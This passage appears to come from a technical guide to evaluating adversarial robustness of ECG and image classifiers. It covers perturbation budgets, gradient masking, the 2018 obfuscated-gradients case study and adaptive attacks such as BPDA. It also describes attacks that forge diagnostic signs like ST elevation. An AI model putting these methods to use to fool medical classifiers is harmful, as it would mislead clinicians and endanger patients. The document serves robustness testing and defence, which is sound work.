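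Experts can help check whether altered inputs still belong to their original class, but the result depends on which alterations they see. Clinicians who reviewed the altered traces from Han and colleagues almost always judged the class unchanged, but those alterations were computed to fool a network. A stricter test would be to move each recording as far toward the nearest recording of another class as the budget allows, then ask cardiologists to diagnose it.

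### Why image budgets do not carry over

The best-known budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017 and published their networks. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, notes that testing new ℓ∞ attacks on those networks became common practice. A shared budget makes results comparable, but it may not match any real attacker's limits.

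A limit on the size of the change doesn't carry over even from one set of images to another. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a handwritten digit after noise of up to 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The usual limit for digits is almost ten times the one for CIFAR-10.

A budget of 8/255 is harder to interpret for signals than for images, because pixel values have the same range in every image but voltages have no shared range. On a recorder that covers 10 millivolts (mV), 8/255 of the range (3.1%) is 0.31 mV. That is larger than a normal P wave, the small bump produced by the heart's upper chambers, which is usually below 0.25 mV. If the developer instead rescales each recording to have a standard deviation of 1, the same budget is 3.1% of a standard deviation, which is a different voltage for each recording.

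### Converting the budget to microvolts

To find the real budget, multiply the scaled budget by the number that the preprocessing divided by. For two recordings with standard deviations of 0.2 mV and 0.5 mV, the results are:

| Scaled ε | Standard deviation 0.2 mV | Standard deviation 0.5 mV |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 6 µV | 16 µV |
| 0.05 | 10 µV | 25 µV |
| 0.2 | 40 µV | 100 µV |
| 0.5 | 100 µV | 250 µV |

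When each recording is divided by its own standard deviation, the same budget in scaled units allows a different change in microvolts for each one. Noise and baseline drift raise the standard deviation, so the attacker gets the largest budget on the recordings with the most noise and drift, even though their P waves are no taller. Fixing the budget in microvolts and treating the scaling as part of the classifier corrects this. The attack then alters the unscaled trace and computes its gradients through the scaling step.

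Familiar ECG measurements can help in choosing the limit. A common limit on the internal noise of a diagnostic ECG machine is 30 µV from peak to trough. A perturbation of ±10 µV spans at most 20 µV and stays within that, while one of ±25 µV can span 50 µV. In most leads, cardiologists use a threshold of 0.1 mV (100 µV), or one millimetre on standard ECG paper, for elevation of the ST segment, the stretch after the heartbeat's main spike. Such elevation can be a sign of a heart attack. A perturbation of ±100 µV can therefore create a diagnostic sign, and one of ±25 µV can push a borderline trace over the threshold. For a classifier that only separates heart rhythms, erasing or imitating P waves matters more than changing ST elevation.

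*SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025, preprint) describes an attack with budgets on this scale. The attack adds the same smooth waveform to every recording, limited to 0.1 mV in the limb leads and the first chest lead and 0.2 mV in the other chest leads. It succeeded on 82.46% of recordings against the network used to compute the waveform, and 90.2% of these successes produced a diagnosis of heart attack. The waveform raised the ST segment, and cardiologists judged changes of this size consistent with real ST elevation.

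This is a serious forgery, but it may not be a fault in the classifier. The diagnosis is wrong if the true label is the patient's condition, but it may be right if the label is what a cardiologist would read from the trace. An evaluator who uses budgets of this size has to state which definition of the label they are using.

Evaluations also need to state the unit of the attacker's budget. Han and colleagues give theirs as 10 with no unit, and Jia and Liao, citing a later version of that work, treat it as 10 µV. If the 10 referred to some other scale, a replication at 10 µV would test an attacker with a different budget.

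### How norm and signal length interact

A change to $d$ samples satisfies a standard inequality, stated for example in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026):

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty .$$

The two norms are equal when only one sample changes, and the factor $\sqrt d$ applies when all samples change by the same amount. Changing each of the 3,000 samples in a ten-second ECG by 10 µV has an ℓ2 size of 10 × √3,000, or about 550 µV. All of the following changes therefore use up the same ℓ2 budget of 0.55 mV:

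- 10 µV on every sample, which lies within the noise limit above;
- 0.1 mV on 30 consecutive samples, enough to raise the ST segment of one heartbeat to the diagnostic threshold;
- a single spike of 0.55 mV, which a reader would probably dismiss as interference.

An ℓ2 budget alone doesn't distinguish between these. Evaluators who use one should add a cap on the change to any single sample.

The change an ℓ2 budget allows per sample depends on the recording's length. The PhysioNet recordings last from 9 to about 60 seconds, or 2,700 to 18,000 samples. An ℓ2 budget of 0.55 mV, spread evenly, changes each sample by 10.5 µV in the shortest recording and 4.1 µV in the longest. Resampling a signal at a higher rate also reduces the change per sample, although it adds no time to the recording. Dividing the ℓ2 size by $\sqrt d$ gives the root-mean-square change per sample, which stays comparable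 across lengths. An ℓ∞ budget needs no conversion, but a longer recording still gives the attacker more samples to change.

### Accuracy as a function of the budget

Robust accuracy at one budget can be a poor predictor of robust accuracy at another. Durgule's clothing classifier, trained at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, kept 73% accuracy at that budget but only 8% at 0.2. The ranking of two classifiers can also change with the budget. In the earlier example of two ECG classifiers whose smallest harmful changes both average 10 µV, the one with the higher robust accuracy at 5 µV has the lower at 15 µV (0% versus 50%).

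Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against $\varepsilon$. An attack that finds the smallest harmful change for each recording, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, gives the whole curve in one run, since the evaluator only has to sort the sizes of these changes. PGD needs a separate run for each value of $\varepsilon$, or a binary search for each recording.

The curve starts at clean accuracy and can only fall, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. It crosses 50% at the median size of the smallest harmful change found, counting recordings that the classifier already gets wrong as zero. The drop is steep if many recordings become misclassified at about the same budget, and gradual if some are far more fragile than others. The true curve may be lower, because attacks can miss harmful changes.

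The range of budgets tested should extend until accuracy collapses, because at large budgets the evaluator knows in advance how low accuracy should fall. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. For an ECG, the equivalent budget is large enough to flatten every trace to a straight line. All recordings then get the same label, and because 5,076 of the 8,528 PhysioNet recordings are Normal, accuracy over the whole set could be at most 60%. At still larger budgets, the attacker can replace the recording with one of another class, and accuracy should reach zero.

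If the measured accuracy curve stays high, the attack is usually failing. But the classifier may really be ignoring changes that matter, as the certified digit network does. Marking the sizes of recorder noise and the smallest diagnostic features on the horizontal axis helps a reader see where high accuracy stops being desirable.

### Robustness to one kind of change and to another

The inequality between the norms also shows how much robustness in one norm guarantees in the other. If a classifier withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 0.55 mV to a signal of 3,000 samples, it also withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 10 µV, because none of those changes exceeds 0.55 mV in ℓ2. But withstanding every ℓ∞ change of up to 10 µV guarantees robustness only to ℓ2 changes of up to 10 µV, which is 55 times smaller than 0.55 mV.

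The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and each allows changes that the other forbids. An image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. A network can therefore be robust at one of these budgets and fail at the other.

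*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks limited the size of the change by its ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), ℓ2 norm or ℓ∞ norm. Others included colour shifts, small movements of pixels and elastic distortions. A network's score on each attack was its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a reference network trained against that attack. The best average score was 67.76.

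The best worst-case score was 3.30, which corresponds to an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. Excessive budgets do not explain the result, because the reference network was about 30 times as accurate under the same attack. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist, and no network averaged above 38.48 against elastic distortions. The closest equivalent for an ECG is slightly stretching and squeezing the time axis.

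These scores measure each attack separately. An attacker who can choose the type of change for each input does more damage. If 60% of inputs survive every ℓ∞ change and 60% survive every ℓ2 change, anywhere from 20% to 60% survive both. *S2O* (2026) reports this share, called union accuracy, for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It pairs an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Dai and colleagues list networks trained with 8/255 and 0.5 together. Researchers have no agreed way to convert a budget in one norm to a budget in another, so a union accuracy is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states every budget.

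*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 networks. Its abstract and results differ on what the gap measures, so the 2023 benchmark remains the better evidence.

Jia and Liao found that an ECG network trained on PGD examples scored 90.2% for robustness to their smooth waveform, but a network trained on the waveform scored only 2.98% against PGD. These scores are probably not robust accuracies, because a third network, trained on both, also scored 90.2% with a clean accuracy of 71.2%, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The difference is still large enough to show that training against one kind of change can leave a classifier vulnerable to another.

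### Are norm-bounded attackers realistic?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that research on small bounded changes has little to do with security. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Attackers mostly need to preserve some content or avoid suspicion. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Likewise, an insurer who receives a fraudulent ECG has no original to compare it with, so the trace only has to look plausible.

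Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but a large one in any norm. Similarly, if the main spike of an ECG rises by 1 mV over nine samples, shifting the trace by one sample, or a three-hundredth of a second, changes the voltages on that slope by about 0.11 mV. That is 11 times a budget of 10 µV.

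To test the objection, they took the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They let an attacker change the background by any amount, as long as the digit and a narrow border around it stayed intact. Accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

They also describe an attacker who submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% accuracy on them, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

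Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissents on this point. He argues that errors differ in how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attacks occur. A rough calculation shows how. The adversarially trained network has at most 45.8% robust accuracy. Suppose that the ordinary network fails on every attacked image. If a share $q$ of images comes from an attacker, the adversarially trained network is right more often only when

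$$0.873(1-q) + 0.458q > 0.952(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to exceed about 15%. The threshold would be lower if errors on attacked images cost more than ordinary errors.

Carlini and colleagues reply that failure under small bounded changes almost certainly implies failure under realistic ones. For an attacker who can edit the stored file, this follows directly from the threat model. That attacker may make any change that preserves the diagnosis, including one of 10 µV, so an adversarial example at 10 µV is already a successful attack.

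The argument is weaker for an attacker who has to inject a signal while the device is recording. *ECGadv* lists several obstacles: the device filters the signal, and the attacker can't align the disturbance exactly with the heartbeat and has to prepare it from other recordings. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes injected beats that change the waveform far more than any small budget would allow. These beats must work on any heartbeat, even when their position is imprecise. Such an attacker can make larger changes than a norm bound allows, but can't make most of the small, finely tuned ones.

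Jia and Liao report that a single waveform limited to 10 µV is not an effective attack when added to every recording, although changes of that size computed separately for each recording are. Even at 0.1–0.2 mV, a fixed waveform computed on one network fooled a different network on only 16.60% of recordings with an older method, compared with 58.09% with theirs. If a classifier fails against 10 µV changes computed for each recording, that is good evidence that some attacker can fool it, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of how often an attacker with physical constraints would succeed.

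The evidence supports both sides, because one makes a claim about classifiers that fail a test and the other about classifiers that pass. If a classifier fails at a small budget, it is unsafe against anyone who can edit its input, and the evaluator doesn't need a more realistic test to show that. If it passes, the evaluator still needs to test it with the changes that its threat model permits. For an injected signal, the evaluator can use gradients to search for the single waveform, within a stated limit in microvolts, that causes the most errors after random delays and the device's filter are applied.

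## Why can a classifier resist gradient attacks and still be easy to fool?

A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss to find a change to the recording that fools the classifier. If the computed slope is zero, wrong or misleading, the attack fails, even though a small change may still fool the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes the smallest change that fools the classifier harder to find, but no larger.

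Uesato and colleagues use a broader term, obscurity, for the gap between the worst loss within the budget and the loss a particular attack achieves. Obscurity can be high even when the gradients are usable. For example, the defence whose accuracy they reduced from 75% to 0% passes each image through a denoising network before classifying it. Its developers had computed their attack on the classifier alone, and ordinary PGD through both networks broke it.

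### How the gradient gets lost

Rounding is the simplest cause. Suppose an ECG classifier first rounds every voltage to the nearest 5 µV. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Yet a change of 5 µV always alters the rounded value. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, has the same effect. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Under its developers' own attack, a CIFAR-10 network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 0% with the same limit on perturbation size.

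Randomness inside a classifier can also make gradient attacks fail. If the classifier randomly shifts or rescales each input, the gradient differs from one run to the next, and a step that raises the loss in one run may lower it in another. One defence randomly resizes and pads images. Its developers attacked a small set of fixed patterns, reported 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred all ten times it was run.

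Very long computations can also destroy the gradient, because the software multiplies the derivatives from every stage. If a defence cleans the input in 1,000 rounds and each round multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the gradient shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. If each round multiplies it by 1.1, it becomes too large to store. PixelDefend uses a model of what images normally look like to change each input, one pixel at a time, into a more probable image. Its developers considered an attack on the whole system impractical and claimed 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with approximate gradients, and Uesato and colleagues reduced it to about 10% without gradients.

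The problem has since recurred with defences that use diffusion models to clean an image by removing noise over many rounds. According to Talluri's review, a 2025 study found that earlier evaluations of these defences had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws. The defences' robustness collapsed once the researchers corrected both errors.

### A worked case: multiplying the logits by 100

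Suppose that a detector separates AF from normal rhythm, and that its logits for a normal recording differ by 1.2. The probability it gives to AF is $p = 1/(1+e^{1.2})$, or about 0.23. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -p\,\nabla_x m,$$

where $m$ is the margin. Raising the loss therefore means lowering the margin, which is what the attacker wants.

Multiplying all the logits by 100, as in the earlier example with four classes, leaves the labels and the robustness the same, but the margin is now 120, and $p$ is about $8\times10^{-53}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores $p$ as zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, and PGD does not change the input.

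Random restarts don't help much. In the earlier calculation for a 9,000-sample ECG, changing every sample by 5 µV in the most harmful direction lowered the margin by 4.5, while random changes of that size typically shifted it by about 0.05. Scaling raises these figures to 450 and 5. The harmful change still causes an error, but a random start leaves the margin near 120, where the computed gradient is also zero.

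The gradient becomes unreliable well before it vanishes. Once the margin exceeds about 17, the probability of the true class rounds to 1. The computed gradient then loses the part that lowers the true class's logit and keeps only the part that raises the other class's logit. Between margins of about 17 and 103, PGD still moves, but possibly in a poor direction.

Dividing the logits by 100 or using the margin loss restores the attack. An evaluator can detect the problem by counting the attack steps at which every entry of the gradient is zero.

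A network can resist gradient attacks and still be easy to fool even if nobody tried to defend it. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots, an easy task. They ran 20-step PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each network classified correctly. For a 20-layer network, the first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubbles. For a smaller network, it was zero on all the filled bubbles but none of the empty ones. A margin-based loss adapted to two classes overcame the problem.

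The undefended PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues tested in 2013 had flat regions that stopped gradient attacks much as gradient masking does, although Mahmood and colleagues believe that all examples of masking before their own came from defences. An ECG detector with two easily separated classes could have the same fault. Harder training examples may help, but not reliably. When the ballot networks were also trained on borderline marks, the 20-layer network had a zero first gradient on only 179 of the 1,000 bubbles, but the smaller network still had one on 498 of the 500 filled bubbles.

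### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks can produce gradient masking without any unusual component in the network. The training attack always jumps the full distance $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient, so the network can reduce its training loss by becoming accurate at that one point. For example, suppose that the margin along this direction is

$$m(t) = 1 - 6t + 6t^2,$$

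where $t=0$ is the original recording and $t=1$ is the edge of the budget. FGSM jumps to $t=1$, where the margin is 1 again, and fails. PGD with steps of 0.25 finds an error on its first step, where the margin is −0.125.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) compared networks trained on single-step and multi-step attacks. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly.

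| Training | No attack | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| FGSM, 8/255, successful run | 67.0 | 33.5 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| FGSM, 8/255, overfitted run | 78.0 | 73.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Of the two networks trained with FGSM at 8/255, one is about as robust as the PGD-trained network and the other has no robustness. The network trained at 16/255 is more accurate on images altered by FGSM than on unaltered ones. Since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, that result alone shows that the attack is not measuring robustness.

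The collapse can come late in training. In a run described by Zhao and colleagues, it came after 20 passes through the training data. An evaluator needs to test the final version of the network, because an earlier version may have been robust.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. None of the nine had a mathematical proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

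The table gives each network's accuracy under these attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. The ℓ2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Defence | Method | Data | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
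| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Looks for inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Varies the image's size and position | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
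| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples computed on an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 15% |

Defense-GAN is the defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly for a matching image, and it often altered these examples enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. The 55% accuracy therefore comes from a flaw in the search, and a better attack might remove it.

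Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, and the study found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it. Uesato and colleagues tested the same method with an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Accuracy was 51% under this attack and 47% under PGD, and the attack succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Cascade adversarial training was also as robust as its developers claimed, but those claims were modest, since ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% accuracy at the same budget.

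Adding a defence that masks gradients to adversarial training can make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30% under a new, stronger attack. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The encoded network had trained on adversarial examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist strong ones.

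The sample covers one conference in one year, so "seven of nine" doesn't estimate the rate for defences in general. But the developers of all nine had argued that their defences withstood adaptive white-box attacks, so an evaluator can't accept such a claim without testing it.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking, because a working gradient attack shouldn't produce them:

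- A single-step attack causes more errors than an iterative one. The iterative attack searches the same region with more information, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack causes more errors than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker could run the black-box attack too. Adversarial examples computed on another network reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, when the developers' white-box attack had left 80%.
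- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per input, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random changes are normally much less harmful than computed ones.
- A larger budget does not cause more errors, although it permits more changes.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero, although the attacker could then replace the whole recording. PGD failed this test on some of the ballot networks.

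A masked classifier may show few of these signs. Gomes identified six masked networks, and unlimited PGD brought accuracy to zero on five of them. One of those five was trained with Feature Scatter. At 8/255, its accuracy was 71.5% under single-step FGSM and 67.5% under PGD, which is iterative. A black-box attack was only half a point stronger than PGD, at 67%, and doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD to 61.5%. Yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39%.

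Catastrophic overfitting reverses the first sign, with PGD causing far more errors than FGSM. Gomes therefore treats such a large gap as another warning. But an undefended network in the same study had 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, so the gap may only show that FGSM is weak.

False alarms are also possible. Gomes counts a network trained with PGD at 16/255 as unmasked, yet its accuracy was 38% under PGD and 36% under the black-box attack. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 0.5 or 1, which suggests that each test used only 100 or 200 images, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

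A model can fail at large attack budgets even when its apparent robustness at small ones is false. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences that compress and rebuild images, argues that failure at large budgets makes robustness at small ones more likely to be real, but one of Gomes's networks is a counterexample. PGD left it 11.5% accuracy at 8/255, 4% at 16/255 and 0% with an unlimited budget, while AutoAttack left it 0% even at 8/255. A more informative check, also in *Keep It Real*, replaces the defence's gradient with random noise and repeats the attack. For one compression method, the attack did about as well with noise, which suggests that the original gradient was of little use to the attack.

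Passing all these checks shows only that the attacks' results are consistent with one another. They may all be missing the same adversarial examples.

### Measuring the gradient directly

Gomes also proposes scores for the degree of gradient masking. One of the two best compares the directions in which FGSM and 10-step PGD change an image, with 1 meaning the same direction. Among defended networks, the masked ones scored between 0.07 and 0.48, and the others between 0.58 and 0.79.

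Part of this agreement is built in, because Gomes had used the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks to decide which networks were masked. PGD easily broke the three undefended networks, although they scored between 0.06 and 0.29, in the same range as the masked ones. A low score therefore shows that one gradient step is a poor guide, but not that PGD will fail.

Evaluators can also compare the computed slope of the loss with a measured one, which they get by moving the input slightly in a random direction and recording how much the loss changes. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports mismatches mostly between 0.001 and 0.01 and concludes that the defence's gradients are not masked.

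The gradient check may be weaker evidence than it seems. The median gradient length was 1.67. For the usual 224 × 224 colour images, with three values per pixel, the slope in a random direction would typically be about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. If the reported mismatches are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slopes. Even a perfect match would only show that the software computes derivatives correctly. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, the gradient at the original image is correct, but a full step along it goes past the images that the classifier gets wrong.

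### Planting a known adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a classifier that certainly has an adversarial example. For an ECG, their procedure would be:

1. Make randomly altered copies of a recording, some well within the budget and at least one exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to separate the copies at the limit from the original and the other copies. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the recording.
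3. Run the original attack on this new classifier. Each copy at the limit is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
4. Run a random search with about the same number of tries. If it succeeds nearly as often, the test is too easy.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of recordings. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose evaluations had all been too weak, and it flagged 11 of them. In one case, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, and the evaluation code had let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. Fixing the code and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 increased the success rate on the test to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

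In one of the two evaluations that the test missed, the attack pushed inputs away from the classifier's predicted label rather than from the true label, so it sometimes corrected mistakes. The test can't detect this fault because the planted classifier starts with no mistakes. In the other evaluation, random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so even a weak attack could pass. The defence in that evaluation appears to be Feature Scatter, which also showed few of the usual warning signs.

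Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. An attack can therefore refute a claim of robustness and still miss many adversarial examples.

Zimmermann and colleagues present their test as a complement to the indicators of attack failure that Pintor and colleagues developed in 2021. Those indicators check a gradient attack for problems such as vanishing gradients as it runs, which can help explain why the attack failed. The planted example tests whether an attack can succeed, and it also works for attacks that don't use gradients.

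### Masking in adversarially trained networks

Multi-step adversarial training doesn't rule out gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows this with label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class a probability somewhat below 1. Moderate smoothing can improve robustness, but in the paper's case study, heavy smoothing during adversarial training masked the gradients and inflated the measured robustness.

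A margin loss fixes the logit-scaling problem but does not guarantee an effective search for adversarial examples. Talluri describes work on "imbalanced gradients", where one of the two logits in the margin has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the attack in a poor direction. An attack that treats the two logits separately found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

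Talluri also offers an automatic detector and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged were masked. But that figure does not show how many masked networks the detector missed.

TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that it sometimes produces networks that appear more robust in tests than they are, and recommends against fully trusting the standard version as a baseline for tasks with several classes. Talluri attributes the problem to particular combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of images per training step. Because the problem appears in only some training runs, a manufacturer that retrains an ECG classifier has to repeat the masking checks on the new network, even if the training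 method is the same.

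## What does an adaptive attack do that a standard attack does not?

A standard attack, such as PGD with the cross-entropy loss, runs the same way on every classifier. An evaluator designs an adaptive attack for one defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. The budget and the threat model stay the same, but the evaluator can change the loss, the gradient computation or the search method. If the adaptive attack finds more errors, it gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

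### From reading the defence to breaking it

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe how they developed attacks on thirteen published defences. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Read the paper and the code to learn how the defence labels an input. The code is often more useful than the explanation in the paper.
2. Form a hypothesis about why known attacks fail. For example, the gradient may be zero, or a detector may respond to something that only the usual attacks produce.
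3. Test the hypothesis with a cheap experiment, such as running PGD for ten times as many steps or plotting the loss along one direction.
4. Write a loss that gradient descent can optimise, and choose a method for optimising it.
5. Use what the attempt revealed to revise the hypothesis, and repeat.

They began with plain gradient descent and added complexity only when it failed, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

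One of the thirteen defences combined three networks, four scores and a detector. Random changes with many restarts brought its accuracy on handwritten digits below 50% after a few thousand tries, which suggested the defence was sensitive to noise. But the classifier also mislabelled unaltered images 5–10% of the time, because it estimated its scores from random samples and the estimates varied widely. An attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier got it wrong. Using more samples would fix this, so the team kept looking for an attack that would still work after the fix.

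### Covering the whole system

The attack has to cover everything between the recording and the final decision. Suppose that an ECG system filters the recording with a function $g$, labels it with a network $f$, and rejects it if a detector's score $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An attack on this system succeeds only if

$$f(g(x')) \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad s(x') \le \tau .$$

An attack computed on the network alone may rely on high frequencies that the filter removes, or produce recordings that the detector rejects. Either way, the system looks more robust than it is. The evaluator should also report how many unaltered recordings the detector rejects, since a detector that rejects everything would stop every attack.

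The search can still focus on one component, as long as the evaluator counts successes against the complete system. One of the thirteen defences computed log(exp(y)) as its last step, which mathematically returns $y$ unchanged but made the computed gradients unstable. Leaving this step out of the attack was enough to break the defence.

### BPDA and a pipeline that rounds voltages

When a function $g$ comes before the classifier, the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by the derivative of $g$. That derivative may be zero or may not exist. But many such functions change the input only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$ and the derivative of the identity function, which is 1, is a reasonable substitute:

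$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u),y)\,\big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

The simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real system, including $g$, in the forward pass. It treats $g$ as the identity only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

The earlier pipeline rounds every voltage to the nearest 5 µV, so the true derivative is almost always zero. In this example, the rest of the classifier is the simplified linear one from earlier, in which each of 9,000 samples shifts the margin by 0.0001 per microvolt. The margin starts at 2, and the original voltages are spread evenly between the rounding steps. The table shows PGD with BPDA attacking this classifier, using a budget of 5 µV and steps of 1 µV.

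| Attack step | Change to each sample | Samples with a new rounded value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 µV | 0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 µV | 20% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 µV | 40% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 µV | 60% | −0.7 |

PGD would never move from a margin of 2.0 using the true derivative, but with BPDA it causes an error on the third step, just as it would without rounding. The identity works well as a substitute here because a change of 1 µV moves only one rounded value in five, but moves it by 5 µV, so the average change is still 1 µV.

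Rounding does protect the classifier if the original voltages are already multiples of 5 µV. It then removes any change smaller than 2.5 µV, so no attack limited to such changes should succeed, with or without BPDA.

In software, the evaluator can write the rounded voltage as $x + c$, where $c$ is the rounding error, and tell the program to treat $c$ as a constant. Removing the rounding from both the forward and backward passes is a mistake, because the evaluator then measures the attack's progress on a recording that the classifier never receives. Athalye and colleagues tried the equivalent of this mistake on two image defences, and the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. They also warn that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

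An adaptive attack can replace any layer that lacks useful gradients with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. For example, some ECG pipelines cut a recording into heartbeats before classifying it. An evaluator can recompute the cut points on every forward pass and treat them as fixed on the backward pass.

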